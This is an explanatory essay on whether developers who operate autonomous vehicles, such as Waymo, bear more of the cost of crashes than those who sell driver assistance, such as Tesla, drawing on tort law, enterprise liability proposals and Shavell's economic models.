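# Does Operating Their Own Systems Make AI Developers Bear the Costs of Harm?

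## What is the difference between operating an autonomous system and selling it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that does a task without a person directing each step. Its developer can keep the system and charge people for what it does, as a taxi company charges for rides, or sell it to customers who then run it themselves. This choice affects who pays when the system hurts someone, and possibly how hard the developer works to prevent that. Road vehicles are useful for studying the question because both arrangements now exist on a large scale, often on the same streets.

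Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operates its own taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides across California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Tesla sells its self-driving software to drivers. Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco, uses it in his own Model Y. *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (TechSpot, 2026) describes one trip on which his car steered itself through residential streets, got past a construction zone on Geary Boulevard, climbed Twin Peaks and parked at a viewpoint. Hashimi estimates that he relies on the software about 95% of the time.

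Hashimi is still the driver under California law, so he has to watch the road for the whole trip and may not text while the software steers. A passenger in a Waymo has no such duties, because Waymo is responsible for the driving.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers describe the difference with a scale from 0 to 5, which the engineering association SAE International sets out in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The most important boundary for responsibility is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human supervises it, noticing and correcting its mistakes in time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the product in Hashimi's car, is this kind of driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards, the product is an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that can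 do the whole driving task for a sustained period. A Level 3 system may still need a person to take over when it reaches its limits, but a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without help, which is why a Waymo can travel empty.

SAE International assigns the levels according to the role that the design gives the human, not how well the system drives or what the human actually does. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is negligent, but is still the driver. Similarly, software that completes nearly every trip without a correction remains at Level 2 as long as its maker requires someone to supervise it. The maker therefore has some say over whether its product counts as driver assistance. Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, note that Tesla has consistently told regulators that Full Self-Driving is only driver assistance,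 despite the name. Tesla now sells the product in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany objected that the old name was misleading, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

An automated driving system can drive without a supervisor only under the conditions its developer designed it for, which engineers call its operational design domain. These can include places, types of road, weather, times of day and speeds. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Robotaxi companies usually draw a boundary on a map and may exclude particular roads inside it. Regulators can add further limits.

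In SAE's usage, to operate a vehicle is to drive it, so Hashimi operates his Tesla and the software operates the Waymo, though SAE warns that lawyers may use the word differently. A wider notion, operational control, is more useful for asking who bears the cost of harm. It is the continuing power to decide where, when and for whom a system runs, and to monitor, change and stop it. A fleet-operated car is run as a service by the developer or its partner, and the developer is responsible for the driving. An owner-operated car belongs to a customer, who decides when to use the system and, with today's driver assistance, must supervise it.

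### Five powers of an operator

Operational control consists of five powers, and a seller can keep some of them. Carmakers used to lose contact with most of their cars once dealers sold them. That changed with telemetry, which sends data from the car to its maker, and over-the-air updates, which let the maker change the car's software remotely.

Tesla has most fully given up control over where its system runs, whereas Waymo decides which streets its taxis may enter. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's US owner's manual, customers can use the system on any type of roadway and switch it on at any speed below 85 miles per hour. They also choose how it drives, from a "Sloth" setting that stays under the speed limit to a "Mad Max" setting that drives faster and changes lanes more often. Letting customers choose where to use the system is at least as much a commercial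 decision as a technical one, because a car with maps and a navigation system could refuse to engage the software outside a list of approved roads.

Sellers differ widely in how closely they can monitor a system after selling it. An automated driving system can record what its sensors detected and what commands its software gave, and fleet operators generally add people in remote centres who can see through the car's cameras. These assistants do not normally steer, but they might suggest a way around roadworks before the software carries on driving. Smith and Wansley cite one company whose robotaxis needed such help every four to five miles in late 2023. Makers of driver assistance may know far less. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports from both kinds of company. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions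 that private individuals own most cars with Level 2 driver assistance, so a manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Manufacturers with good telemetry, however, may have detailed data almost at once. Tesla also points a camera at the driver, which the owner cannot switch off. But a Tesla owner in difficulty gets a chime and an instruction to take over, whereas a robotaxi can usually get help from a person at a remote centre.

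Sellers and operators can both update their cars' software, but an operator does not need to persuade owners to accept a change before it takes effect. All the robotaxis in a company's fleet carry more or less the same software, so in a sense, as Smith and Wansley put it, they have the same driver, and a lesson from one collision can reach every car. Tesla also sends updates over the air and tells owners to download them as soon as they can. In December 2023 it recalled all its models with Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, after concluding that the system's controls might be insufficient for a product that needs constant human supervision. The recall covered some two million cars, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024), and Tesla repaired them with software. One part of the remedy changed how drivers turn Autopilot on, but in cars already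 on the road Tesla made this change optional, though it could have made it compulsory. Owners had to find the setting in a menu and could reverse it afterwards. NHTSA found in its own tests that a driver could do so while the car was moving. In April 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because drivers could reverse the change and because cars that had already received the update had crashed.

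Smith and Wansley describe four options for a developer that discovers a danger in its software. It can send out a correction at once and risk a new fault, suspend or limit the service, put the cars into a more cautious mode, or do nothing. A fleet operator can do any of these, and can keep its cars in the depot the same afternoon. A seller with remote access to its software has much the same technical means, but suspending the system would withdraw something that customers have paid for and may depend on, and they would presumably object. The operator gives up fares, while the seller faces refunds and angry owners. Which of these losses is greater will vary, but they fall on different people, and the seller has more to explain to its customers.

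Sellers can also refuse particular users, as Tesla does. A driver who ignores several warnings to pay attention loses the software for the rest of the trip, which Tesla counts as a "strikeout". Tesla suspends the software for a week after five strikeouts, removes each strikeout after three and a half days without another, and may permanently ban people who use a device to fool the monitoring. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* describes a man who lost the feature in October 2025 because of his "recent driving data" and complained that he was still paying $100 a month for it. This power matters more to Tesla than to Waymo, because an inattentive Waymo passenger endangers nobody.

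So as a seller, Tesla can still update the software, refuse users and do much of the monitoring, and it has at least the technical means to stop the software. It no longer chooses the roads or supervises the driving from moment to moment. Operating and selling are better understood as two ends of a range, and several arrangements already lie between them. Tesla runs its own robotaxi service in six US metropolitan areas, though each car in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety driver. From the second quarter of 2027, it plans to let customers add cars they own to that fleet, where Tesla will operate them. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that unsupervised driving in customers' cars will at first be available only in this form.

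The Cybercab, a Tesla without a steering wheel, separates ownership from control even further. Tesla is looking for companies to buy whole fleets of them (Dow, 2026, *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*). It has also said that individual customers may receive one by the end of 2026, although they would have no way to use it, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*. No Level 4 car, which can travel without a human driver, was on sale to private buyers when Truslow and Higgins of the Eno Center for Transportation published a 2026 report with funding from the ride-hailing company Lyft. They expect that such a car would need subscriptions for remote assistance and digital maps. If they are right, the maker would remain involved in every trip, and knowing who owns the car would reveal little about who controls it. AI models vary in a similar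 way, from those that the developer runs on its own servers to those that anyone can download.

### External costs and the rules of liability

Control matters to the people around a car because much of the harm from driving falls on them. An external cost is one that an activity imposes on people who neither carry it out nor pay for it. If a car injures a pedestrian and nobody compensates her, her medical bills are an external cost of driving. Smith and Wansley list others that robotaxis may impose, such as congestion, particles from worn tyres and the filming of people in the street. Lawsuits after crashes do little about any of these. A company internalizes a cost when it bears one that would otherwise fall on someone else. Accident law is the main way to make companies do this after a crash.

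Suppose a car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, causing $100,000 in losses. If the driver was reading a text message, he is liable for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. If he was driving as an employee of a taxi company, the company has to pay for his carelessness even if it chose and trained him well. This is vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for the wrongs of someone acting on its behalf. If instead the brakes failed because of a defect, the cyclist has a product liability claim against the maker or seller of the car. And if the law held taxi companies strictly liable for collisions, the company would owe the money without any proof of carelessness, even if the driver was faultless and the taxi well maintained.

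When more than one party is to blame for an injury, the rule of comparative fault divides the damages according to each party's share of the blame. Suppose a cyclist suffers $100,000 in damages, and a court puts 50% of the blame on the driver for texting, 30% on the carmaker for a brake defect and 20% on the cyclist for riding without lights. In the simplest version of the rule, the driver owes $50,000, the carmaker owes $30,000 and the cyclist absorbs the remaining $20,000. A company that sells driver assistance therefore benefits from having a human driver who can bear a share of the damages. Tesla reminds its customers, "You are driving Model S at all times."

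### Why operators might be safer

Waymo has published crash figures that compare well with those of human drivers. If fleet-operated cars are safer than owner-operated ones, there are at least three possible reasons, which are easy to confuse.

If companies that operate their own cars have fewer crashes than companies that sell them, one reason may be that an operator has to pay for more of the harm its cars cause, so preventing crashes saves it more money. Regardless of who pays, an operator can also see more of what goes wrong and has more ways to fix it. Its cars may be better too. The average vehicle in the United States is more than twelve years old, and Smith and Wansley expect robotaxi fleets to stay much newer, with careful maintenance and regular replacement. Finally, developers that were already cautious, or whose technology was already good, may be the ones that choose to operate.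 A company whose software sometimes needs a human to take over within a second can sell driver assistance, but it cannot responsibly run a taxi without a driver.

Thought experiments help to separate these explanations. Suppose a new law made Tesla pay for every crash with its software engaged and changed nothing else. If Tesla then invested more in safety, incentives would be the cause. Suppose next that Waymo kept its remote centres and its data but no longer had to fear lawsuits, regulators or the loss of customers. If its cars remained just as safe, incentives had contributed little to their safety. Finally, suppose a court ordered a careless developer to stop selling its system and run a fleet. If the crashes continued at the old rate, selection would explain much of existing operators' good record. The explanations also call for different policies. Changes to liability law can give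 sellers an operator's incentives, but they cannot by themselves give a seller the means to see a crash or quickly turn weak technology into strong technology.

Whether operating a system makes its developer bear the costs of harm, and therefore invest more in safety, is a question about incentive, which is hard to separate from capability because each affects the other. A company that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to hire remote staff and study every near miss, so some of what looks like superior capability may be the result of incentive. Incentive can also reduce capability, because an operator that bears more of the cost of harm could decide to record less data. Detailed records help engineers prevent the next crash, but they also help an injured person's lawyers, and Smith and Wansley observe that companies may make "strategic decisions" about what data to retain where no law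 requires them to keep it.

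## Why might operating a system make its developer bear more of the harm?

Enterprise liability is the principle that a business should pay for the accidents its activity characteristically causes, even when no one was careless, just as it pays for fuel and wages. American employers have covered workplace injuries on roughly this basis for more than a century, through workers' compensation, but liability for road accidents still depends mostly on negligence. Lawyers and economists debated the principle long before self-driving cars existed. A developer that runs its own taxis looks much like the businesses they had in mind, and their arguments give some reason to expect operators to take more care than sellers.

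### The case for enterprise liability

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of accident law, argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a carmaker could prevent a $1,000 collision with a $50 sensor, and the driver could prevent it only with $200 of extra attention, the carmaker should pay. Steven Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that this idea assumes either party could have prevented the accident alone. That assumption fits a robotaxi ride fairly well, because the company can prevent crashes and the passenger can do almost nothing. It fits supervised driving less well, because avoiding a crash may take both an attentive driver and software that keeps the driver attentive.

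The party that could prevent a harm most cheaply might not do so even if it were liable. Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), therefore looks for the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm cheaply and would do so if it had to pay for it. He thinks consumers generally don't qualify, because they misjudge risks and because their health and disability insurers charge them the same premium no matter how dangerous the products they use are.

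Shavell's contribution was to separate the decision of how carefully to do something from the decision of how much of it to do. Suppose a company spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when the total, x + p(x)h, is lowest. A strictly liable company pays both parts of that total, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. A company liable only for negligence will choose the same level if courts set the legal standard there, because meeting the standard costs less than falling short and paying damages.

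Negligence and strict liability lead to different amounts of risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of taxi drivers who take proper care but still sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, the drivers owe the pedestrians nothing, so competition keeps the cost of the injuries out of fares and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries and people take fewer rides.

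In the simplest version of the theory, strict liability leads to fewer trips but does not make each trip safer. It does make trips safer when courts cannot observe a precaution or work out how much of it a company should take. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A software developer takes many such precautions, such as studying near misses or running another week of simulations before an update. A court would struggle to judge how much of this work is reasonable, but a company that pays for every crash has to work that out for itself.

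The legal philosopher Gregory Keating defends enterprise liability on grounds of fairness. He argues that the people who benefit from a risky activity should share the cost of the injuries it causes, rather than leaving it to those who happen to be injured. This argument would still hold if liability had no effect on safety, whereas the economists' argument would be much weaker.

### What a developer expects to pay

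A developer deciding how much to spend on safety can estimate what a crash would cost it. A simple formula for the expected cost is:

p × (d × s × min(H, A) + R)

Here p is the chance of a harmful crash and H is the harm it does. Some victims never trace the harm to the developer or never make a claim, so d is the chance that they do both. The developer's share of the damages is s. A is the money it has available to pay them, including insurance, and min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. R covers other losses, such as customers who leave or permits that regulators withdraw. Dividing the whole expression by p × H gives the internalized share, the fraction of the expected harm that the developer ends up paying for. (Strictly, the cap applies to the developer's own part of the bill, so the formula is too low for a developer that owes only part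 of the damages and has less money than H.)

Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and prevents one crash a year that would do $10 million of harm. It is clearly worth buying from society's point of view. Four invented developers would reach different decisions:

| Developer | d | s | min(H, A) | R | Cost of the crash to the developer | Internalized share | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
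| Wealthy operator | 1 | 1 | $10m | $0 | $10m | 100% | Yes |
| Seller that shares the blame with drivers | 1 | 1/3 | $10m | $0 | $3.3m | 33% | No |
| The same seller, if a crash also costs it $2m in sales | 1 | 1/3 | $10m | $2m | $5.3m | 53% | Yes |
| Operator with only $4m in assets and insurance | 1 | 1 | $4m | $0 | $4m | 40% | No |

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury assigned Tesla about a third of the blame. If a crash causes $10 million in harm, a seller that bears a third of it would buy any precaution that prevented the crash for less than $3.3 million. It would turn down precautions that cost between $3.3 million and $10 million, even though they cost less than the harm they prevent. Sharing the blame may therefore have little effect on obvious, cheap improvements and a large effect on difficult ones.

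Operating a system probably affects s more than it affects any other term, because a robotaxi has no human driver to take part of the blame. According to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, Waymo accepts liability as the operator in every city it serves, including Austin and Atlanta, where Uber looks after the cars.

Operating may also raise d. A person hit by a robotaxi can usually see whose car it was, and the company has records of what the software did. A person hit by a supervised Tesla may see only a careless driver and never learn that software was steering. Even a victim who knows whom to blame may not sue if the harm is small, which would leave both operators and sellers with little reason to prevent dented bumpers. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident is certain to do $100 of harm unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which would cut the chance to 1%. A lawsuit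 would cost the victim $200, so she does not sue, the injurer does not take care, and society loses $100. If victims did sue, the injurer would take care, and the expected total cost, including lawsuits, would be $4.

R can be larger for an operator than for a seller because a robotaxi company needs permission to be on the road and earns its money one ride at a time, while a seller has often been paid before the crash. Robert Rabin, an expert on accident law, predicted in Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets* that fairly few serious incidents would lead to a "relatively hasty retreat" by regulators or by the companies. If he is right, R could be much larger for an operator than any damages it pays. R could also be large for a seller with a valuable brand, as the third row of the table illustrates.

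### Making carmakers pay for every crash

If the problem is that sellers have a low s, the law could raise it. Logue proposed this in a 2019 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Under his automaker enterprise liability, anyone hurt in a crash could recover from the vehicle's manufacturer by showing that the harm "arose out of the use of" the vehicle, without having to prove carelessness or a defect. The rule would cover every newly sold car, including those that people drive themselves.

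Logue's case rests on his view that negligence law works badly for car crashes. Judges and juries must weigh the costs and benefits of car designs, which they do poorly. Drivers know little about liability law, and few could say how much texting raises their chance of a crash. Car insurers know far more. They can track braking, speeding and late-night trips, and adjust premiums to match. But they have little reason to use this knowledge fully, because they cover only a fraction of the losses. Most states require drivers to carry much less insurance than a single serious injury could cost, and health insurers, disability insurers and taxpayers bear much of the rest.

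He also predicts that carmakers would change how they do business. They might lease cars instead of selling them, so that they could take a car back from a driver whose record had made him uninsurable. They might also prefer to sell to commercial fleets with enough money and insurance to share the cost. If he is right, a company's control over its product may be a result of its liability as well as a cause of it. A comparison of operators with sellers could then confuse the effects of control with those of liability.

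However, Logue expects that his proposal would probably compensate only economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and not pain and suffering. He cites estimates that such non-economic harm is more than twice as large as the economic damage. On those figures, a carmaker that paid for every economic loss would still bear less than a third of the harm, and would be no more likely to buy the $5 million precaution than the seller in the table.

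Kenneth Abraham and Rabin propose a more detailed plan, called Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018). It would apply only to cars at Levels 4 and 5, and would start once these made up about 25% of registered vehicles. Manufacturers would pay into a national fund to compensate passengers, pedestrians and cyclists injured by the operation of these cars. Victims would receive unlimited medical expenses, up to $1 million for lost wages and up to $500,000 for specified long-term injuries. The heirs of someone killed could receive up to $1 million. In return, victims would generally give up the right to sue. Owners would remain responsible for their own negligence, such as failing to install a software update.

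How manufacturers pay into the fund matters a great deal for safety. At first, Abraham and Rabin would charge them according to market share. If a company with 20% of the market makes cars that cause one extra $10 million crash, and the fund passes on the full cost, the company pays $2 million and its competitors pay $8 million. The company would therefore not spend $5 million to prevent the crash. To address this, Abraham and Rabin would switch to charges based on each manufacturer's injury record once there was enough data. After the switch, a seller and an operator with the same safety record would pay the same amount.

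Neither plan is law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in May 2026 that the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on liability for self-driving cars, so state law and the ordinary rules of negligence and product liability still apply. The scholars also do not want the same rule for every use of AI. Logue would keep enterprise liability for physical injuries but not extend it to AI that gives financial advice, because an adviser cannot insure its customers against a falling market. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that negligence will suit some uses of AI, and product liability, strict liability or special legislation will suit others.

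### What if customers pay for safety?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that when people can bargain easily, they may reach the same efficient outcome whoever the law makes liable. This suggests a serious objection to the idea that sellers underinvest in safety. If a seller pays for only a third of the harm and its customers bear the rest, customers should be willing to pay more for a safer car, and the seller would then invest in safety to earn the higher price.

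Suppose the seller in the table has 1,000 customers, and each year one of them suffers the $10 million crash. Each customer faces an expected loss of $10,000 a year, of which the seller would pay $3,333. A customer who understood this would pay up to $6,667 a year more for a car without the risk. The precaution costs $5,000 per car. The seller saves $3,333 in damages and can charge up to $6,667 more, so it buys the precaution even though its legal share of the harm is only a third.

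In Shavell's models, when customers know how dangerous each company's product is, they compare full prices, meaning the market price plus the accident losses they expect to bear themselves. Companies compete to lower the full price, so they take the right amount of care whether or not they are liable.

This requires customers to know the risk of the particular product they are buying. Shavell compares it to food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know only how often restaurants in general make people ill, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen more thoroughly cannot charge more for a meal, because diners can't tell that it is safer. All the restaurants then stay dirty, even though diners are right about the average risk. Car buyers have more information than diners do, but comparing the crash risk of two software versions is hard even for specialists, and an update can suddenly change which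 one is safer.

A careful seller could get around this by promising to pay for crashes itself, since the same promise would cost a careless competitor more. But Shavell notes that customers who underestimate the risk see little benefit in paying more for a car with such a guarantee, so they may choose a cheaper one without it. Overconfident drivers would presumably be the least willing to pay for the guarantee, even though they need it most.

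Insurance weakens customers' demand for safety even when they are well informed. Suppose health and disability insurers cover $6,000 of each customer's remaining $6,667 and charge everyone the same premium. The customer now gains only $667 from the precaution. The seller saves $3,333 in damages, so their combined gain is $4,000, which is less than the precaution costs.

The objection fails most clearly when the victim is a stranger. A pedestrian takes no part in the sale of the car and cannot pay Tesla to make it safer. The buyer will care about her injuries partly out of conscience, but he has a financial reason to care only to the extent that he expects to pay for them. If he has little money and the minimum insurance, he may not expect to pay much. So the market gives a seller a stronger reason to protect people inside the car than people outside it. A robotaxi company also has to attract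 passengers, so the two business models probably differ more in how much they protect people outside the car than in how much they protect occupants.

### Crashes that other people start

Even with no driver to blame, an operator can still blame other road users for a crash. Matthew Wansley, a co-author of *Regulating Robotaxis*, thinks this is the main flaw in the current rules for autonomous vehicles. His paper *The End of Accidents* (2021) uses real-world driving data to argue that the most advanced vehicles rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid preventable ones that begin with someone else's mistake.

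Suppose human drivers who run red lights do $10 million of damage a year in collisions with a robotaxi fleet. Better prediction software would cost $5 million and allow the robotaxis to avoid all of these collisions. If courts put 90% of the blame on the human drivers, the operator saves only $1 million by preventing the crashes, so it will not buy the software. The human drivers might be willing to pay for it, but they have no practical way to do so.

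Wansley proposes contact responsibility, under which a company would pay for every crash in which its vehicle touches another vehicle, a person or property, regardless of fault or cause. In the example, the operator would now save $10 million and buy the software. Wansley hopes companies would then treat crashes as engineering problems, including those that lawyers would call someone else's fault.

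Other people might take less care if a robotaxi company always pays. In Shavell's models, victims who can count on full compensation have no reason to be careful. But he also thinks that real drivers are careful mainly because they fear injury and criminal penalties, and that lawsuits may influence them relatively little. Contact responsibility would leave those fears in place. It would probably do more to change the behavior of companies, which can calculate what a precaution saves, than to make human drivers reckless.

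A harder problem is deciding which crashes to attribute to which car. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell warns that rain, nearby vehicles and the road network may all contribute to a crash, so any enterprise liability scheme needs a way to attribute it. A rule based on contact would be easy to apply, but it would make a company pay when someone drives into its parked car, and not when a motorcyclist swerves around its stalled robotaxi and hits a wall.

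In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) concludes that when autonomous cars collide with each other, holding manufacturers strictly liable for harm to the other vehicle would leave safety and mileage about where they would be with no liability. In his example, a crash costs each of two owners, A and B, $25,000. A's manufacturer pays B $25,000 and recovers this from A through the price of using the car. B's manufacturer compensates A for his own loss. A therefore treats the crash as costing $25,000, the same as if nobody were liable and he bore his own loss, although the total harm is $50,000.

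Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state. A would then pay $25,000 through his manufacturer and also bear his own $25,000 loss, so he would face the full cost. Shavell also discusses a drawback, which is that the rule would not compensate victims.

His criticism of enterprise liability is important but depends on strong assumptions. Buyers in his model demand safer cars when accidents cost them more, so they must be able to tell which cars are safer. When they can't, liability still gives manufacturers a reason to take care that the market does not. The model also covers only collisions between two vehicles that both suffer losses. When a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm, and a company that pays for it faces the full cost. An operator also faces the full cost when two of its own robotaxis collide, if it compensates the passengers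 in both.

### Companies that cannot pay

Liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000. Another of its examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety.

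A robotaxi company can be in the same position. Operating its cars makes it responsible for more of the harm but does not give it more money to pay for that harm. A start-up that operates its own fleet could therefore bear a smaller share of the cost of a very large accident than a rich carmaker that sells driver assistance. A large company can also limit its liability by putting the dangerous work in a small subsidiary or contracting it out, a choice that Richard Brooks has modelled.

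Shavell found that when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, negligence gives it more reason to take precautions than strict liability does, although strict liability is usually considered tougher. Suppose a company with $30 million faces a 10% chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. A $2 million precaution would reduce the chance to 6%, which lowers the expected harm by $4 million. Under strict liability, the company can pay at most $30 million, so the precaution lowers its expected payments by only $1.2 million, from $3 million to $1.8 million, and the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so it will spend $2 million to avoid $3 million in expected payments. This works only if the court knows which precaution to require, and Logue, Abraham and Rabin doubt that it would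 for complex software.

Insurance can help, but the companies that most need it have less reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can check a company's precautions. If it can, it will charge less for good ones, which restores the incentive to take care. If it cannot, the insured company has less to lose from an accident and may take less care than before. Shavell's example is a nuclear plant whose insurer cannot tell how well the plant trains its operators.

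Governments can require companies to have a minimum level of assets or insurance before they do something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that these requirements can improve companies' decisions about whether to take part and how much care to take. But they can also keep out small companies that ought to be allowed in, and compulsory insurance, like voluntary insurance, can weaken the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe it. A robotaxi insurer could fairly easily count crashes and miles, but would find it harder to judge whether next month's software is safe.

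### When paying for everything slows deployment

A company that bears all the harm from its cars may still make the wrong decision if it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a robotaxi fleet would cause $40 million of harm a year and replace human driving that would have caused $100 million. The company would make $30 million a year before damages, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $10 million a year and keep its cars off the road. Yet the fleet would have reduced the harm from accidents by $60 million a year. Nobody would pay the company for that reduction, and the people spared injury would not know who they were.

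Marchant (2012) warned that liability could deter manufacturers even if autonomous vehicles reduced accidents. The risk is greatest when liability rules are more lenient for the old technology than for the new. Under negligence, a human driver who takes proper care does not pay for the accidents that still happen, while a strictly liable robotaxi company does. Logue proposes making the manufacturers of all new cars pay for such accidents. In the example, this would add $100 million to the cost of human driving and $40 million to the cost of the robotaxis, which could then charge more and still win customers. However, his rule would exempt older cars, so this advantage would take years to appear in full.

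Abraham and Rabin expect liability to have little effect on deployment, because they think self-driving cars will be very profitable and payments into a fund are more predictable than lawsuits. This is their judgement, and they don't estimate the profits or the payments. Waymo offers some support, since it has expanded while accepting liability as the operator. But Waymo has the backing of one of the world's richest companies, and its expansion doesn't show how many smaller companies stayed out of the market because of liability, or how much faster Waymo might have grown without it.

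Lost permits could discourage deployment more than damages do. If a $10 million crash also cost an operator $50 million in lost business, its internalized share would be 600%. It would be willing to spend up to $60 million to prevent $10 million of harm, or it might not run its cars at all. The operator would then have too much incentive to prevent the crash, whereas a seller that pays a third of the harm has too little.

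Enterprise liability could also be an expensive way to compensate people. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, notes that many victims already have health insurance that would pay their hospital bills. A company's liability insurance covers the same injuries again, and customers pay for it through higher prices. If strict liability prevents only a few injuries, the people it is meant to protect could lose more through higher prices than they gain in safety. Geistfeld therefore sees victims' existing coverage as a reason not to make companies insure the same people twice. Logue also starts from the fact that victims' own insurers cover much of the harm, but sees it as the reason consumers do not demand safer products. Abraham and Rabin would reduce the duplication by making their fund pay first and leaving health insurers to cover the rest, though people would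 save money only if their health premiums fell as a result.

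## Who pays when a self-driving car crashes?

Suppose a car leaves the road and hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong. Her medical bills, lost wages and pain amount to $3 million in harm. Who she can claim against and how much she is likely to collect depend on whether the car was a Waymo, a Tesla or a Mercedes.

### A pedestrian hit by a Waymo

A pedestrian hit by a Waymo car would bring a claim against Waymo. Changing Lanes reports that Waymo is responsible for the driving even in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber looks after the cars. There is no driver to sue and no driver's insurer to negotiate with. If depot staff in one of those cities had missed the cause of the crash, such as a worn tyre, the two companies could presumably divide the bill later.

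Waymo chose this position, which the law might not have required. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* says a court could find the vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of the driving system or the remote operator at fault in a Level 4 crash. The pedestrian's lawyer might therefore sue several companies at once. Texas requires robotaxi companies to have insurance or insure themselves, but its permit rules do not settle who must accept liability. When the newsletter Changing Lanes argued in 2026 that permits should depend on accepting liability, no jurisdiction had adopted such a rule.

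Even if Waymo is legally responsible for the car's driving, the pedestrian has to show that the car drove carelessly or had a defect to win compensation. That should be easy if the car left the road, but harder if she stepped out from behind a van, because Waymo could argue that a careful human driver would have hit her too. The law on this is unsettled. Scholars have proposed judging the software against a "reasonable computer driver", and Greenberg Traurig notes that some courts have imposed strict liability, though no legislature has adopted either standard.

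Her $3 million claim would probably fall within Waymo's insurance. California, Nevada and Arizona require at least $5 million of cover for driverless testing, while Texas, Florida and Illinois require commercial-level cover without a stated amount. Some insurers also work with fleet operators to model risk from how the cars are used. If an insurer raises its premiums after a bad year, the operator ends up paying for its crashes even though the insurer paid the claims. Outsiders can't tell how strong this effect is, because the operators of the largest fleets do not publish how they divide the risk with their insurers. Tesla also has not disclosed how it insures its own robotaxis in Austin.

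Operators are also responsible for traffic violations that injure nobody. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car makes an illegal U-turn or passes a stopped school bus, and the state considers these notices when it decides on permits. When a supervised Tesla does the same thing, the person in the driver's seat has committed the violation.

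Waymo has never lost a jury verdict on the scale of those against Tesla, and Changing Lanes attributes this to Waymo's acceptance of liability in advance. Another possible reason is that a company with nobody else to blame settles strong claims against it early, as the robotaxi company Cruise did when it paid an injured pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. Nobody can calculate what share of the costs of harm Waymo bears without knowing what it pays in settlements.

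### A pedestrian hit by a Tesla

If a privately owned Tesla hits a pedestrian while Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is on, the obvious person for her to sue is the driver. The manual's reminder that the owner is always the driver cannot take away her right to sue Tesla, because she never agreed to it. But her lawyer can use the reminder to show that the driver was careless, and Tesla can use it to show that it warned the driver.

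The claim against the driver is also much cheaper to bring. The lawyer needs to prove only that the driver was not watching the road. To bring a claim against Tesla, the lawyer must hire engineers, obtain crash data and persuade a jury that the design was defective. If the injuries were minor and the driver well insured, most lawyers would probably stop at the driver. Tesla would pay nothing, and the insurer would raise the driver's premium. The crash would cost Tesla money only if insurers began to charge more to insure its cars than others and buyers took that into account.

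Few drivers have enough insurance to cover a $3 million injury. Suppose the driver has $250,000 of cover and no other assets, and a jury puts two-thirds of the blame on him and a third on Tesla. He owes the pedestrian $2 million and Tesla owes her $1 million, but she collects only $1.25 million. Some states would let her collect the driver's unpaid share from Tesla as well. In the others, she and her health insurer bear the remaining $1.75 million, the largest share of the loss, even though she had no say in how the car was designed or driven.

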